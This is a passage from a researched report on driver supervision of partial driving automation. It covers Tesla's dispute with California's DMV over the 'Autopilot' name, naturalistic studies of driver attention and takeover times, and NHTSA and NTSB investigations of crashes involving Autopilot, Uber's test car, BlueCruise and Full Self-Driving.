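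On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted these findings but softened the penalty, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licences.

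Four days earlier, Tesla had sued in the Superior Court of California to reverse the DMV's order and regain the right to use both names, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. Its main factual defence is that nobody could buy or use either feature "without seeing clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous", as it wrote in a filing quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026).

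The AutonoDrive experiment gives this defence some support, since nearly everyone who received accurate instructions understood that they had to keep watching. But warnings may not be enough. Drivers who knew their duty still believed that the car would save them in situations where it would not, which gave them less reason to perform that duty well. Recognising that a name exaggerates may not help much either. In the AutonoDrive group, 42 per cent thought the name did, but the group as a whole still overestimated the system. Similarly, a driver can accept the word "Supervised" in Tesla's new wording and still misjudge which situations need supervision.

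Tesla has had more success against its own customers. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California buyers sue as a group over the self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The drivers have since asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. In a separate lawsuit, a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash in 2025, as *DMV decides not to suspend Tesla sales in California over deceptive marketing* (2026) notes.

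### Marketing rules in the UK and China

California's regulator reached a finding more than four and a half years after the first advertisements it complained of, and the cars remained on sale throughout. Britain has tried to set rules in advance with the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which creates a process for authorising vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally without a person monitoring them. The Act lets ministers reserve certain words and symbols for authorised vehicles, and makes it an offence for a business to use them to market anything else. A second offence covers any marketing likely to confuse users about whether a vehicle can drive itself, even if it uses no reserved words. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

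China acted faster, after a fatal crash in March 2025. A Xiaomi SU7 that had been driving with its assistance system on hit a barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three people. Xiaomi said that the system had detected an obstacle and issued a warning, and that the driver had taken over seconds before the impact. The following month, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in dozens of carmakers and suppliers and told them not to exaggerate what their systems could do. It barred terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" from advertisements for driver assistance.

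A list of banned words is easier to enforce than a general ban on misleading people, but also easier to get around. The AutonoDrive brochure could have used a different name for the system and kept the photograph of the driver with her hands behind her head. The British offence of confusing users could cover the photograph, but prosecutors would have to show that it was likely to mislead. None of these rules directly changes what drivers learn from months of smooth commuting.

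### Objectivity and disclaimers in criminal justice

The promises made to courts and police forces tend to concern objectivity or accuracy rather than full automation. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which funded the development of the PSA, promoted it as an objective, data-driven aid to judges. The score is objective in the sense that two clerks who enter the same record will get the same result. The recommendation is less objective because it reflects local officials' tolerance for risk. The instructions for judges to weigh the score with other information are also more modest than the promotion.

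COMPAS came with similar instructions. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections predicted that staff would disagree with a tool of this kind in about 10 per cent of cases, because of circumstances it does not take into account, and encouraged them to override the score when they did. The state's Supreme Court quoted this guidance in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The guidance is more candid than most advertising, but staff still have to work out which scores to override.

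The gap between what sellers promise and what they tell users to do is wider for face recognition software, which compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database of known faces. Clearview AI, which sells such software to police, advertises accuracy above 99 per cent, based on US government tests, but tells officers to treat a match as a lead and confirm it by other means. Both statements can be right, because a blurred picture from a shop's camera may be much harder to match than the test photographs. An officer who remembers only the percentage may see little need to confirm a match.

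The driving experiments can't show how far such promises sway judges or police officers, who have professional training and sometimes strong doubts about the software. Drivers have also often seen the advertisements and chosen the car, whereas a county or police department usually chooses the software, and the judge or officer may receive little more than the output and the disclaimer. These disclaimers are less useful than a carmaker's. Tesla's manual warns drivers about construction zones and cyclists, which they can look out for, but an instruction to use their own judgement doesn't help judges or officers identify the cases in which the score is likely to be wrong.

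## Do drivers keep watching the road?

Surveys can show what drivers expect of a partially automated car, but not whether they supervise it. To find that out, researchers put cameras in cars, lend them to volunteers for several weeks, and count how often the drivers look away, let go of the wheel or pick up a phone. This is called naturalistic research because the drivers go about their normal lives. Much of it comes from the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), often in partnership with IIHS. The samples are small, and the cameras record only eyes and hands, so a driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else counts as attentive.

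### A month with Pilot Assist

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent ten people a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist. The longer these drivers used the system, the more likely they were to handle electronics or take both hands off the wheel. IIHS had announced the results in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), then found errors in how analysts had coded the video. According to the correction notice, after a month with Pilot Assist the drivers were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

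IIHS's notice may have mixed up two comparisons when it gave the figure of 17. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) analysed the same ten drivers again, along with 19 new ones. The original ten had both hands off the wheel for 0.5 per cent of their time with Pilot Assist in the first fortnight and 6.2 per cent in the second. In this analysis, the odds of having both hands off with Pilot Assist rose about tenfold over the month, and in the second fortnight they were about 17 times the odds in manual driving. The estimate of 17 is also very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 3 to 88.

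All 29 drivers came from the Boston area and drove a 2017 model for four weeks. Analysts coded about 140 hours of video from motorways and similar roads. They looked for "visual-manual" activities, which take the eyes and at least one hand, such as eating, grooming or using a phone. Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups by software version. The first update kept the automatic steering on more continuously, and the second made the reminders to hold the wheel more insistent.

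| Share of time on visual-manual activities | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before both updates (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| Between the updates (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| After both updates (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

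In the first two groups, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled from the first half of the month to the second, but these drivers hardly used the system in the second half. The middle group's 24.7 per cent amounts to about nine minutes of eating, grooming and similar activities across ten drivers. The last group used Pilot Assist far more and spent about a third of that time on other activities from the start. But the researchers had recruited this group for its motorway mileage and introduced the system by stressing its benefits, much as the AutonoDrive materials did, so we can't tell whether the drivers, the introduction or the software caused the difference.

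IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) told the public that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. In the first fortnight, two of the groups were distracted less often with it. In the second fortnight, the difference from manual driving across all visual-manual activities combined was statistically significant only for the middle group. The results fit the idea that drivers watch an unfamiliar system closely and relax once it has worked for a while, but they don't establish how large the effect is.

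### Learning the reminders

Most Level 2 cars are designed to keep drivers from relaxing too much. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how drivers respond. They lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to 14 people, 12 of them men, who had never used partial automation, and recorded them for a month.

At the time, Autopilot measured attention only by the turning force the driver applied to the steering wheel. If it detected too little, it showed a small icon and a message on the central screen, with a flashing blue light. If the driver did nothing for about 15 seconds, the car added a tone, then more tones, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. A slight tug on the wheel, or a turn of a small dial on it, stopped the sequence.

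The 14 drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. About 98 per cent of the reminders ended at the silent first stage. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first-stage reminders rose by 26 per cent, while the rate of escalated ones fell by 64 per cent. The share of reminders that began while the driver had a hand on the wheel fell from 80 to 43 per cent. Drivers who let go of the wheel again after a reminder did so after 1.6 seconds on average, and about a second sooner in the fourth week than in the first.

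These drivers had learned how long they could ignore the wheel and how to clear the icon when it appeared. In about 3 per cent of cases they stopped the reminder with a knee or another part of the body. A driver who knows the timing and the required response can fit a text message between two tugs on the wheel and never hear a tone. Because the car's rule is about the wheel, drivers can obey it without supervising anything. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said drivers learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

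Cameras that watch the driver's face change what drivers must do to avoid an alert, but drivers can learn to meet that requirement too. Pnina Gershon of MIT calls brief glances at the road or touches of the wheel "check behaviors" when they prevent an alert without restoring attention, according to the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026).

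Tesla's reminders had other faults. About half of them came while the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough. They also drew drivers' eyes away from traffic and to the screen. Drivers looked at the road for 77 per cent of the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder, but only 56 per cent of the time during it.

Mueller and colleagues still see grounds for optimism because drivers clearly responded to the consequences. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, although one driver accounted for 12 of the month's 16. Around the first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers spent looking away from the road rose by about 9 percentage points by the fourth week, as did the share they spent on unrelated activities. But the analysts coded only the video surrounding reminders, so the study can't show whether drivers paid less attention over whole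 trips. A driver who looks away more often but more briefly may be safer or more dangerous than before.

### Where drivers look

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) compares drivers' glances just before and just after they switched Autopilot off, on 290 occasions in ordinary motorway traffic. This comparison is useful because the driver and the road stay the same while the automation changes. With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time. Their most frequent and longest glances away were down or towards the centre of the dashboard and unrelated to driving, and 22 per cent of these lasted more than two seconds. Drivers did not make up for this time by looking at the road for longer, as their glances at it were about as long as in manual driving.

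One weakness is that people usually switch Autopilot off for a reason, such as an approaching exit, which may itself make them watch the road more closely afterwards. But attention also changes when drivers switch Autopilot on. *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, a study of 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing traffic, found that glances down and to the centre of the dashboard increased immediately afterwards. The proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 per cent. The vigilance decrement in Mackworth's experiments built up over half an hour, so it can't explain such a sudden change. The drivers most likely looked away because they saw a chance to do something else.

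Drivers can keep watching the road while their hands are off the wheel. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, in *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, followed 14 people who each drove for a month with Super Cruise, a hands-free system that monitors the driver with a camera. Across 265 occasions when the system switched itself off, drivers gave 83 per cent of their glance time to the road beforehand and 68 per cent just afterwards. They therefore looked away more just when they had to start steering, perhaps to find out from the display what had happened.

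### When attention holds up

Some newer evidence also shows little decline in drivers' attention to the road with repeated use. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026), Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues had 45 people complete five 25-minute city drives in a Munich simulator over about two weeks. They asked participants to make the journey comfortable and left a tablet with quizzes and videos within reach. A gaze-tracking system warned anyone who looked away for five seconds straight, or for ten seconds in any thirty. Drivers spent near 20 per cent of the time looking away, and this share stayed about the same from drive to drive.

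That share is well below the third of the time that the warning system allowed. But when the automation failed without warning, the researchers found enough critical responses to describe drivers' behaviour as "alarming". Someone can look at the road for four-fifths of a drive and still miss the moment when they need to act, or see the danger and assume that the car will cope.

Drivers' experience of the system's limits also affected how well they supervised it. In one of the two experiments, the system sometimes reached a limit and gave the driver four seconds' warning to take over before it switched off. Nkusi and colleagues concluded that these events kept drivers' trust closer to the system's actual abilities, sustained monitoring and improved interventions. Similarly, Parasuraman found that people whose computer varied in reliability caught more of its errors. Drivers who tested early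 versions of Tesla's Full Self-Driving on public roads said they supervised it constantly, and found this stressful, because it made so many mistakes. Drivers using the more dependable Autopilot said they relaxed over time.

Drivers also choose when to switch the automation on. The systems work best on motorways with clear markings and steady traffic, where looking away is tempting in any car and usually less dangerous than in a busy street. In *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation*, Morando used naturalistic eye-tracking data and found that drivers' glances depended closely on the light and on whether they were following another vehicle, as well as on the automation. Simply comparing assisted with manual driving can therefore make the system seem responsible for behaviour that an easy road would have produced anyway. The Volvo study reduced this problem by leaving out ordinary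 streets, but drivers could still reserve Pilot Assist for the quieter stretches.

The Volvos and Teslas in the month-long studies monitored drivers only through the steering wheel, while many later models track the driver's face or eyes. The older results therefore can't show how much attention people pay in a car sold in 2026. The way drivers learned the system's rules is more likely to apply to newer cars than the percentages are.

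### How long a takeover takes

Attention matters most when the driver has to resume control. Researchers usually measure takeover time from the car's request until the driver brakes, steers or otherwise takes control. A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues found that people take longer when they are holding a phone or looking at a screen, and less time when the danger is urgent or the request comes with a sound or vibration. In a separate experiment without urgent danger, Eriksson and Stanton recorded times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, cite both works and note that the distribution has a long tail of slow responses. The drivers in that tail may be the ones most at risk, and average takeover times give little information about them.

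When a Level 2 system doesn't ask the driver to take over, the delay starts when the car begins to make a mistake and includes the time the driver needs to notice it. Even with a reminder on the screen, the Tesla drivers whose hands were off the wheel took an average of 2.6 seconds to put a hand back on it. A car at 110 km/h covers about 80 metres in that time.

Drivers can touch the wheel by reflex, but they need longer to understand the traffic. A driver who looks up from a phone has to find the nearby vehicles, judge their speed and decide whether to brake or swerve. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, describe an experiment by Pipkorn and colleagues in which a takeover request temporarily drew up to 40 per cent of drivers' gaze to the instruments. That leaves drivers less time to look at the road just when they need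 to catch up with the traffic.

Drivers' steering can suffer as well. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* summarises an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which people who took over from automatic steering to avoid an obstacle strayed further sideways and came closer in time to a collision than people who had been steering all along. A driver could take over quickly and still steer into the next lane, so besides takeover time, recent studies measure how hard drivers brake and how much room they leave.

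### Failures without warning

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the car gives no sign of trouble. At Delft University of Technology, 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road at 50 km/h. On every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had not detected them, and would have hit them if the driver had not intervened. The participants knew that the system might miss things and that they had to correct it.

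On some runs, the driver and the automation steered together throughout. On others, the automation had full control until the driver turned the wheel firmly enough to take it back. Participants reacted more slowly in the second arrangement and came closer in time to hitting the motorcyclist. Across both arrangements, slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of having sufficient control, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. If that holds on real roads, drivers' confidence is a poor guide to how ready they are to take over.

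The experiment probably understates how long an unprepared driver would take to respond, since each participant met eight failures in about 14 minutes of driving. Part of the difference between the two arrangements may also come from the measurement, because the researchers had to define the driver's first response differently for each. They treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method rather than as general findings about drivers.

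### Takeovers on real roads

Many takeovers are far less dramatic. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 of them from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models, then reviewed 6,206 in which the driver carried on in the same lane, leaving out those made for a turn, a lane change or a red light. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off in 65.6 per cent of cases, so most of them were evidently not waiting for it to do so. But the typical lead was only 0.08 seconds, and pressing the brake is often what switches the system off, so the percentage doesn't show that they acted well ahead of danger.

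Better evidence of early action comes from time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In a typical takeover behind another vehicle, the lowest time to collision in the preceding five seconds was 12.8 seconds, which left the driver plenty of room. Drivers also seemed to respond to how the car was behaving. Wang and Zhou built a model of how people brake after taking over, then applied it to the moments before. Drivers were more likely to take over when their car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than the model predicted a human driver would allow. But this comparison improved the prediction of takeovers only slightly, raising the AUC from 0.756 to 0.765.

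Taking over did not end the danger at once. In 2,031 cases the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off, and in 78.5 per cent of these, time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. This can happen even when the driver brakes adequately. If the gap is *s*, the closing speed is *c*, and braking reduces the closing speed by *b* every second, then:

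change in time to collision per second = −1 + *sb*/*c*²

Suppose a car is 40 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. Braking at 2 metres per second squared will bring the closing speed to zero with 15 metres to spare, but the time to collision will fall before it rises. It rises only when *sb*/*c*² is above 1, where *s* is the gap, *b* is the braking and *c* is the closing speed, and here that ratio starts at 0.8. Braking would have to exceed 2.5 metres per second squared for the time to collision to rise immediately.

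Some takeovers left much less time. In a separate review of 749 safety-critical takeovers, Wang and Zhou found that 323 involved a car closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In 40 per cent of those, time to collision fell below two seconds after the driver took over.

The drivers in this collection may be more attentive than most, because the recordings come from cars fitted with openpilot, an add-on driver-assistance system that appeals to enthusiasts. However, the car's factory system was in control in about two-thirds of the clips. Drivers who take over also haven't always caught an error. Tesla drivers have described switching the automation off because a passenger was uneasy or because its behaviour embarrassed them in front of other road users. And because this is a collection of takeovers, it leaves out drivers who should have intervened but didn't.

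## Does a supervising driver prevent crashes?

Most of a driver's successful corrections leave no public record, because the driver brakes or steers and the trip goes on. After a crash, investigators can use police reports, insurance claims and data from the car to work out how supervision failed. It has proved much harder to learn whether supervision prevents crashes overall, because researchers have to compare how often cars crash with and without partial automation.

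### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles. Before closing the case in April 2024, it analysed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on at the time or shortly before. Its engineers studied video, event recorders and data logs in depth for the 446 crashes up to August 2022, but relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts for the 510 in the following year, with video and logs for some.

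The engineers set aside 489 of the crashes and sorted the remaining 467 into the three categories shown in the first three rows below. The counts come from NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

| What NHTSA found | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver had switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
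| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little data to judge | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully on, or was unrelated | 81 | 7 |
| The car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

The 13 fatal frontal collisions killed 14 people. According to NHTSA, misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

For 109 of the frontal collisions, the engineers could estimate how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. That driver would have had at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 with at least ten seconds. In another 42, the driver would have had between two and five seconds, which is little time for someone who first has to look up and put a hand back on the wheel.

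Most drivers did nothing, or acted too late to help much. Vehicle data showed the driver's response in 135 incidents. In 82 per cent of these, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78 per cent the driver steered that late or not at all. In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed hit the side of a lorry turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

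These drivers had nevertheless met Tesla's attention requirements, which Tesla tightened in a recall in December 2023. Those requirements mainly concerned the steering wheel, so a log showing that a driver passed the checks is poor evidence that the driver was supervising.

Closer attention to the road would have helped drivers less in the other two categories. In one, the driver turned the wheel hard enough to switch off Autosteer, but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered it. In 43 of the 55 such crashes NHTSA studied in depth, the impact came less than five seconds after the override. Drivers who override Autosteer can thus cause a crash if they don't realise the car has stopped steering. In the other category, on slippery roads, the car usually left its lane almost as soon as it lost its grip, so the best chance of preventing the crash came earlier,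 when the driver decided whether to use Autopilot in the rain.

None of this gives a crash rate, which would require a complete count of crashes and the number of miles driven with Autopilot on. Tesla learns of crashes mainly through a wireless signal that its cars send when an airbag or similar device fires. The signal can fail if there is no mobile coverage or the crash damages the antenna, and NHTSA found Autopilot crashes for which Tesla had received no signal. The investigation also didn't compare Autopilot users with people steering for themselves, who hit visible objects too, so the 59 crashes can't show which group does so more often.

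### Mountain View

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates selected accidents to find their probable causes, without assigning legal blame. Its report *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the crash that killed an Apple engineer in Mountain View, California, in March 2018.

He was driving to work on a motorway, with Autopilot following another car at about 65 mph. Ahead, an exit split off to the left, and a triangle of unmarked pavement widened between the exit and the motorway until it reached a concrete barrier. About 5.9 seconds before impact, Autosteer turned the car left into the triangle. Two seconds later, the cruise control no longer detected a car in front and began to accelerate the car from 62 mph towards the 75 mph he had set. The car hit the crash cushion in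 front of the barrier at about 71 mph.

The car gave no collision warning because its designers had not built the system to detect that kind of object. The driver did not brake or steer, and the car detected no hands on the wheel from the moment it began to turn. The NTSB concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him and that he relied too heavily on Autopilot. It also blamed Autopilot for steering the car into the triangle, and said the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver had made his inattention easier. He would most likely have survived if the state had repaired the crash cushion, which another crash had wrecked eleven days before.

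He also knew about the fault. Days earlier, Autopilot had steered towards the same area and he had caught it in time, according to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. He had told relatives that it had happened there several times. When a fault recurs, the driver has to catch it every time, and someone who catches an error 95 per cent of the time has only about a 60 per cent chance of catching it ten times in a row. Tesla said the crash could only have happened if he was not paying attention. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the car kept making an error that he had to correct.

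### Tempe

Five days before the Mountain View crash, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing a self-driving car and employed an operator solely to supervise it from behind the wheel and intervene when it went wrong.

According to the NTSB's 2019 report on the crash, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The operator was watching a television programme on a phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing little about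 complacency. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one. Skitka's experiment gives some reason to doubt that a second person would have been enough, although a colleague in the next seat might have told the operator to watch the road.

### Two BlueCruise crashes

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways while a camera checks where they are looking. On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using it in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked.

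NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) describes what the driver-facing camera recorded. In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. He spent longer looking at the central screen, which was probably showing directions to a charging station. The car had alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. It gave no alert in the final five seconds because the monitoring software classified him as distracted only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds reset the timer. The software classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, until the impact. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention.

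The car was also unlikely to stop by itself, which left the driver as the only dependable safeguard. Above 65 mph, its cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this limit because radar and cameras can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking unnecessarily on a motorway is dangerous. Volvo's manual describes a similar limit in Pilot Assist, but Ford's manual did not mention this one. The separate emergency braking system could in principle detect stationary vehicles, but Ford told the investigators that it would not expect current systems to respond to one at high speed in the dark, as in this crash.

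A woman driving ahead of the Ford, in a car without cruise control, saw the stopped Honda and moved into the next lane. This is reasonable evidence that an attentive driver could have avoided the Honda, though she estimated that the Ford hit it 5 to 15 seconds later. The Honda's driver had about four times the blood alcohol level at which Texas presumes a driver is impaired, which may be why he had stopped there.

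Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit two stationary cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, killing their drivers. The NTSB found that the Mach-E's driver was drunk, had probably been using her phone and relied too heavily on the automation. As in the earlier crash, a driver ahead of the Mach-E had swerved around the stopped cars, but this one lost control and hit a barrier.

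Ford pointed out that the investigation found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). This is compatible with NTSB's criticism, because the cruise control ignored stationary cars by design and the attention timer reset as intended. NHTSA's own inquiry into whether BlueCruise can detect stationary vehicles was still open in March 2026 (Jalopnik, *Drivers Behind The Wheel Of Two Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes*).

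Emergency braking can also have too little time to work when a car ahead moves aside and reveals a hazard. In tests that NHTSA (2026) presented, the response depended on the time to collision when the hazard came into view. Emergency braking activated at about 1.7 seconds in all the cars tested. In one pair of runs at 45 mph, a car braked when the hazard appeared 1.74 seconds away but not when it appeared 1.48 seconds away. An attentive driver may do better by looking past the car in front or noticing that it is swerving.

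### The Full Self-Driving inquiries

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, does more of the driving than Autopilot, including changing lanes and responding to traffic signals. It is still a Level 2 system, so the driver has the same duties as with Autopilot but must carry them out in city traffic, where the hazards are more varied.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 58 incidents in which Teslas using self-driving technology had reportedly broken traffic laws. The incidents had led to more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries, according to *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026). Many of the 58 therefore ended without a crash. The driver may have intervened in some of those, but in others the road may have been empty or someone else may have given way.

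A second inquiry concerns poor visibility. NHTSA opened it in 2024 after four crash reports and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. The inquiry covers about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA identified nine crashes in which sun glare, fog or dust was a concern. It found that FSD had failed to detect the poor visibility and did not alert drivers until just before impact, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. In several cases the system lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla said a software update would have affected about a third of the crashes, but NHTSA found failures both before and after updates. Tesla also acknowledged that gaps in its data may have led to underreporting.

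Drivers are especially poorly placed to compensate for the car's errors in poor visibility, because fog and glare impair their eyes as well as the car's cameras. In fog, the driver is most likely to miss a stopped lorry just when the car is most likely to miss it too. A driver could make up for many of the car's errors if the two tended to fail at different times. A late warning makes this worse, since the driver may have taken the car's steady progress as a sign that the road was clear.

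In the most publicised FSD crash of 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, drove straight through a junction where the road ended and into a house on 19 June, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Data from the car showed that he had engaged it but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a 30 mph street. These preliminary findings support Tesla's argument that the driver's action caused the crash, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*. NTSB has not determined why he pressed the pedal. Its final report was due 12 to 24 months after it opened the investigation, according to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash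 in Texas*.

The driver's statement and the car's data are consistent, because he had turned the system on before he overrode it. In a database that records only whether automation was on, this crash could be recorded as either on or off. The crash also shows that a driver's ability to override the system, which supervision requires, can cause harm.

### Why a 62 per cent reduction may mean little

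To compare crash rates, researchers need cars that are alike except for partial automation. IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), looked for them among Nissans and BMWs sold with different combinations of safety features (IIHS, 2024).

HLDI used claims data from insurers that cover 85 per cent of American private passenger vehicles. Nissan Rogues from the 2017 to 2019 model years had 8 per cent fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles if they had forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Adding adaptive cruise control, or Nissan's partial automation system ProPILOT Assist, brought no further benefit. BMWs with collision warning and emergency braking had 13 per cent fewer such claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25 per cent fewer. BMW's partial automation system added no statistically significant improvement.

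Insurance claims include many minor collisions in places where few people use partial automation, so a benefit on motorways could be hidden in claims data. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore compared police-reported crashes of the same models in 17 states from 2013 to 2022. She included only crash types that the systems might prevent, such as running into the vehicle ahead. Her results for the Rogue at first seemed to favour partial automation.

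| Equipment on the Nissan Rogue | Front-to-rear crash rate, compared with no crash-avoidance features |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | 49% lower |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | 54% lower |
| With ProPILOT Assist | 62% lower |

Most of the 62 per cent cannot be due to lane centring, because cars with adaptive cruise control but no lane centring also had much lower crash rates than unequipped cars. Their crash rate was 46 per cent of the rate for unequipped cars, while the rate for cars with ProPILOT Assist was 38 per cent. On this comparison, the step from adaptive cruise control to partial automation could account for a reduction of at most about 17 per cent.

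Cicchino did not attribute even that remaining benefit to the system. If partial automation had prevented the crashes, the benefit should have been larger on motorways, where drivers are most likely to use it, but the benefit was the same on slower roads. Below 37 mph, ProPILOT Assist can't centre the car in its lane unless the car is following another vehicle. Something else about the cars or their owners was probably responsible.

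Headlights were one possible explanation. Rogues of those years came with headlights that IIHS rated poor unless the buyer paid for a premium package, and cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better ones. The differences in crash rates were greatest in the dark. Earlier IIHS research had found that headlights rated acceptable reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15 per cent compared with poor ones. Headlights may not explain the whole difference, but they show how easily researchers can mistake the effect of an expensive car's other equipment for the effect of its automation.

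For the BMWs, Cicchino could examine only crashes in which the car left its lane, because the cars with partial automation also had a better system for preventing frontal crashes. She found no significant effect on either type of road. IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded that partial automation is a convenience like heated seats rather than a safety technology.

That conclusion is reasonable for these cars, but the studies would have had trouble detecting harm. Neither HLDI nor Cicchino knew whether the system was on when a car crashed, and most owners use it only occasionally. If drivers used it for 10 per cent of their miles and it doubled their crash risk during those miles, the car's overall crash rate would rise by only 10 per cent. Better headlights could easily offset that increase. The cars were five to eleven years old when IIHS published the results, which may not hold for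 newer systems.

### When the machine watches the driver

There is much stronger evidence that automatic emergency braking prevents crashes. It reverses the roles. The person drives, and the system monitors the road and brakes if the driver fails to react. Most people leave it on, and because it rarely intervenes, it gives them little reason to look away. Unlike Mackworth's participants, it does not get worse at detecting hazards during a long, uneventful trip.

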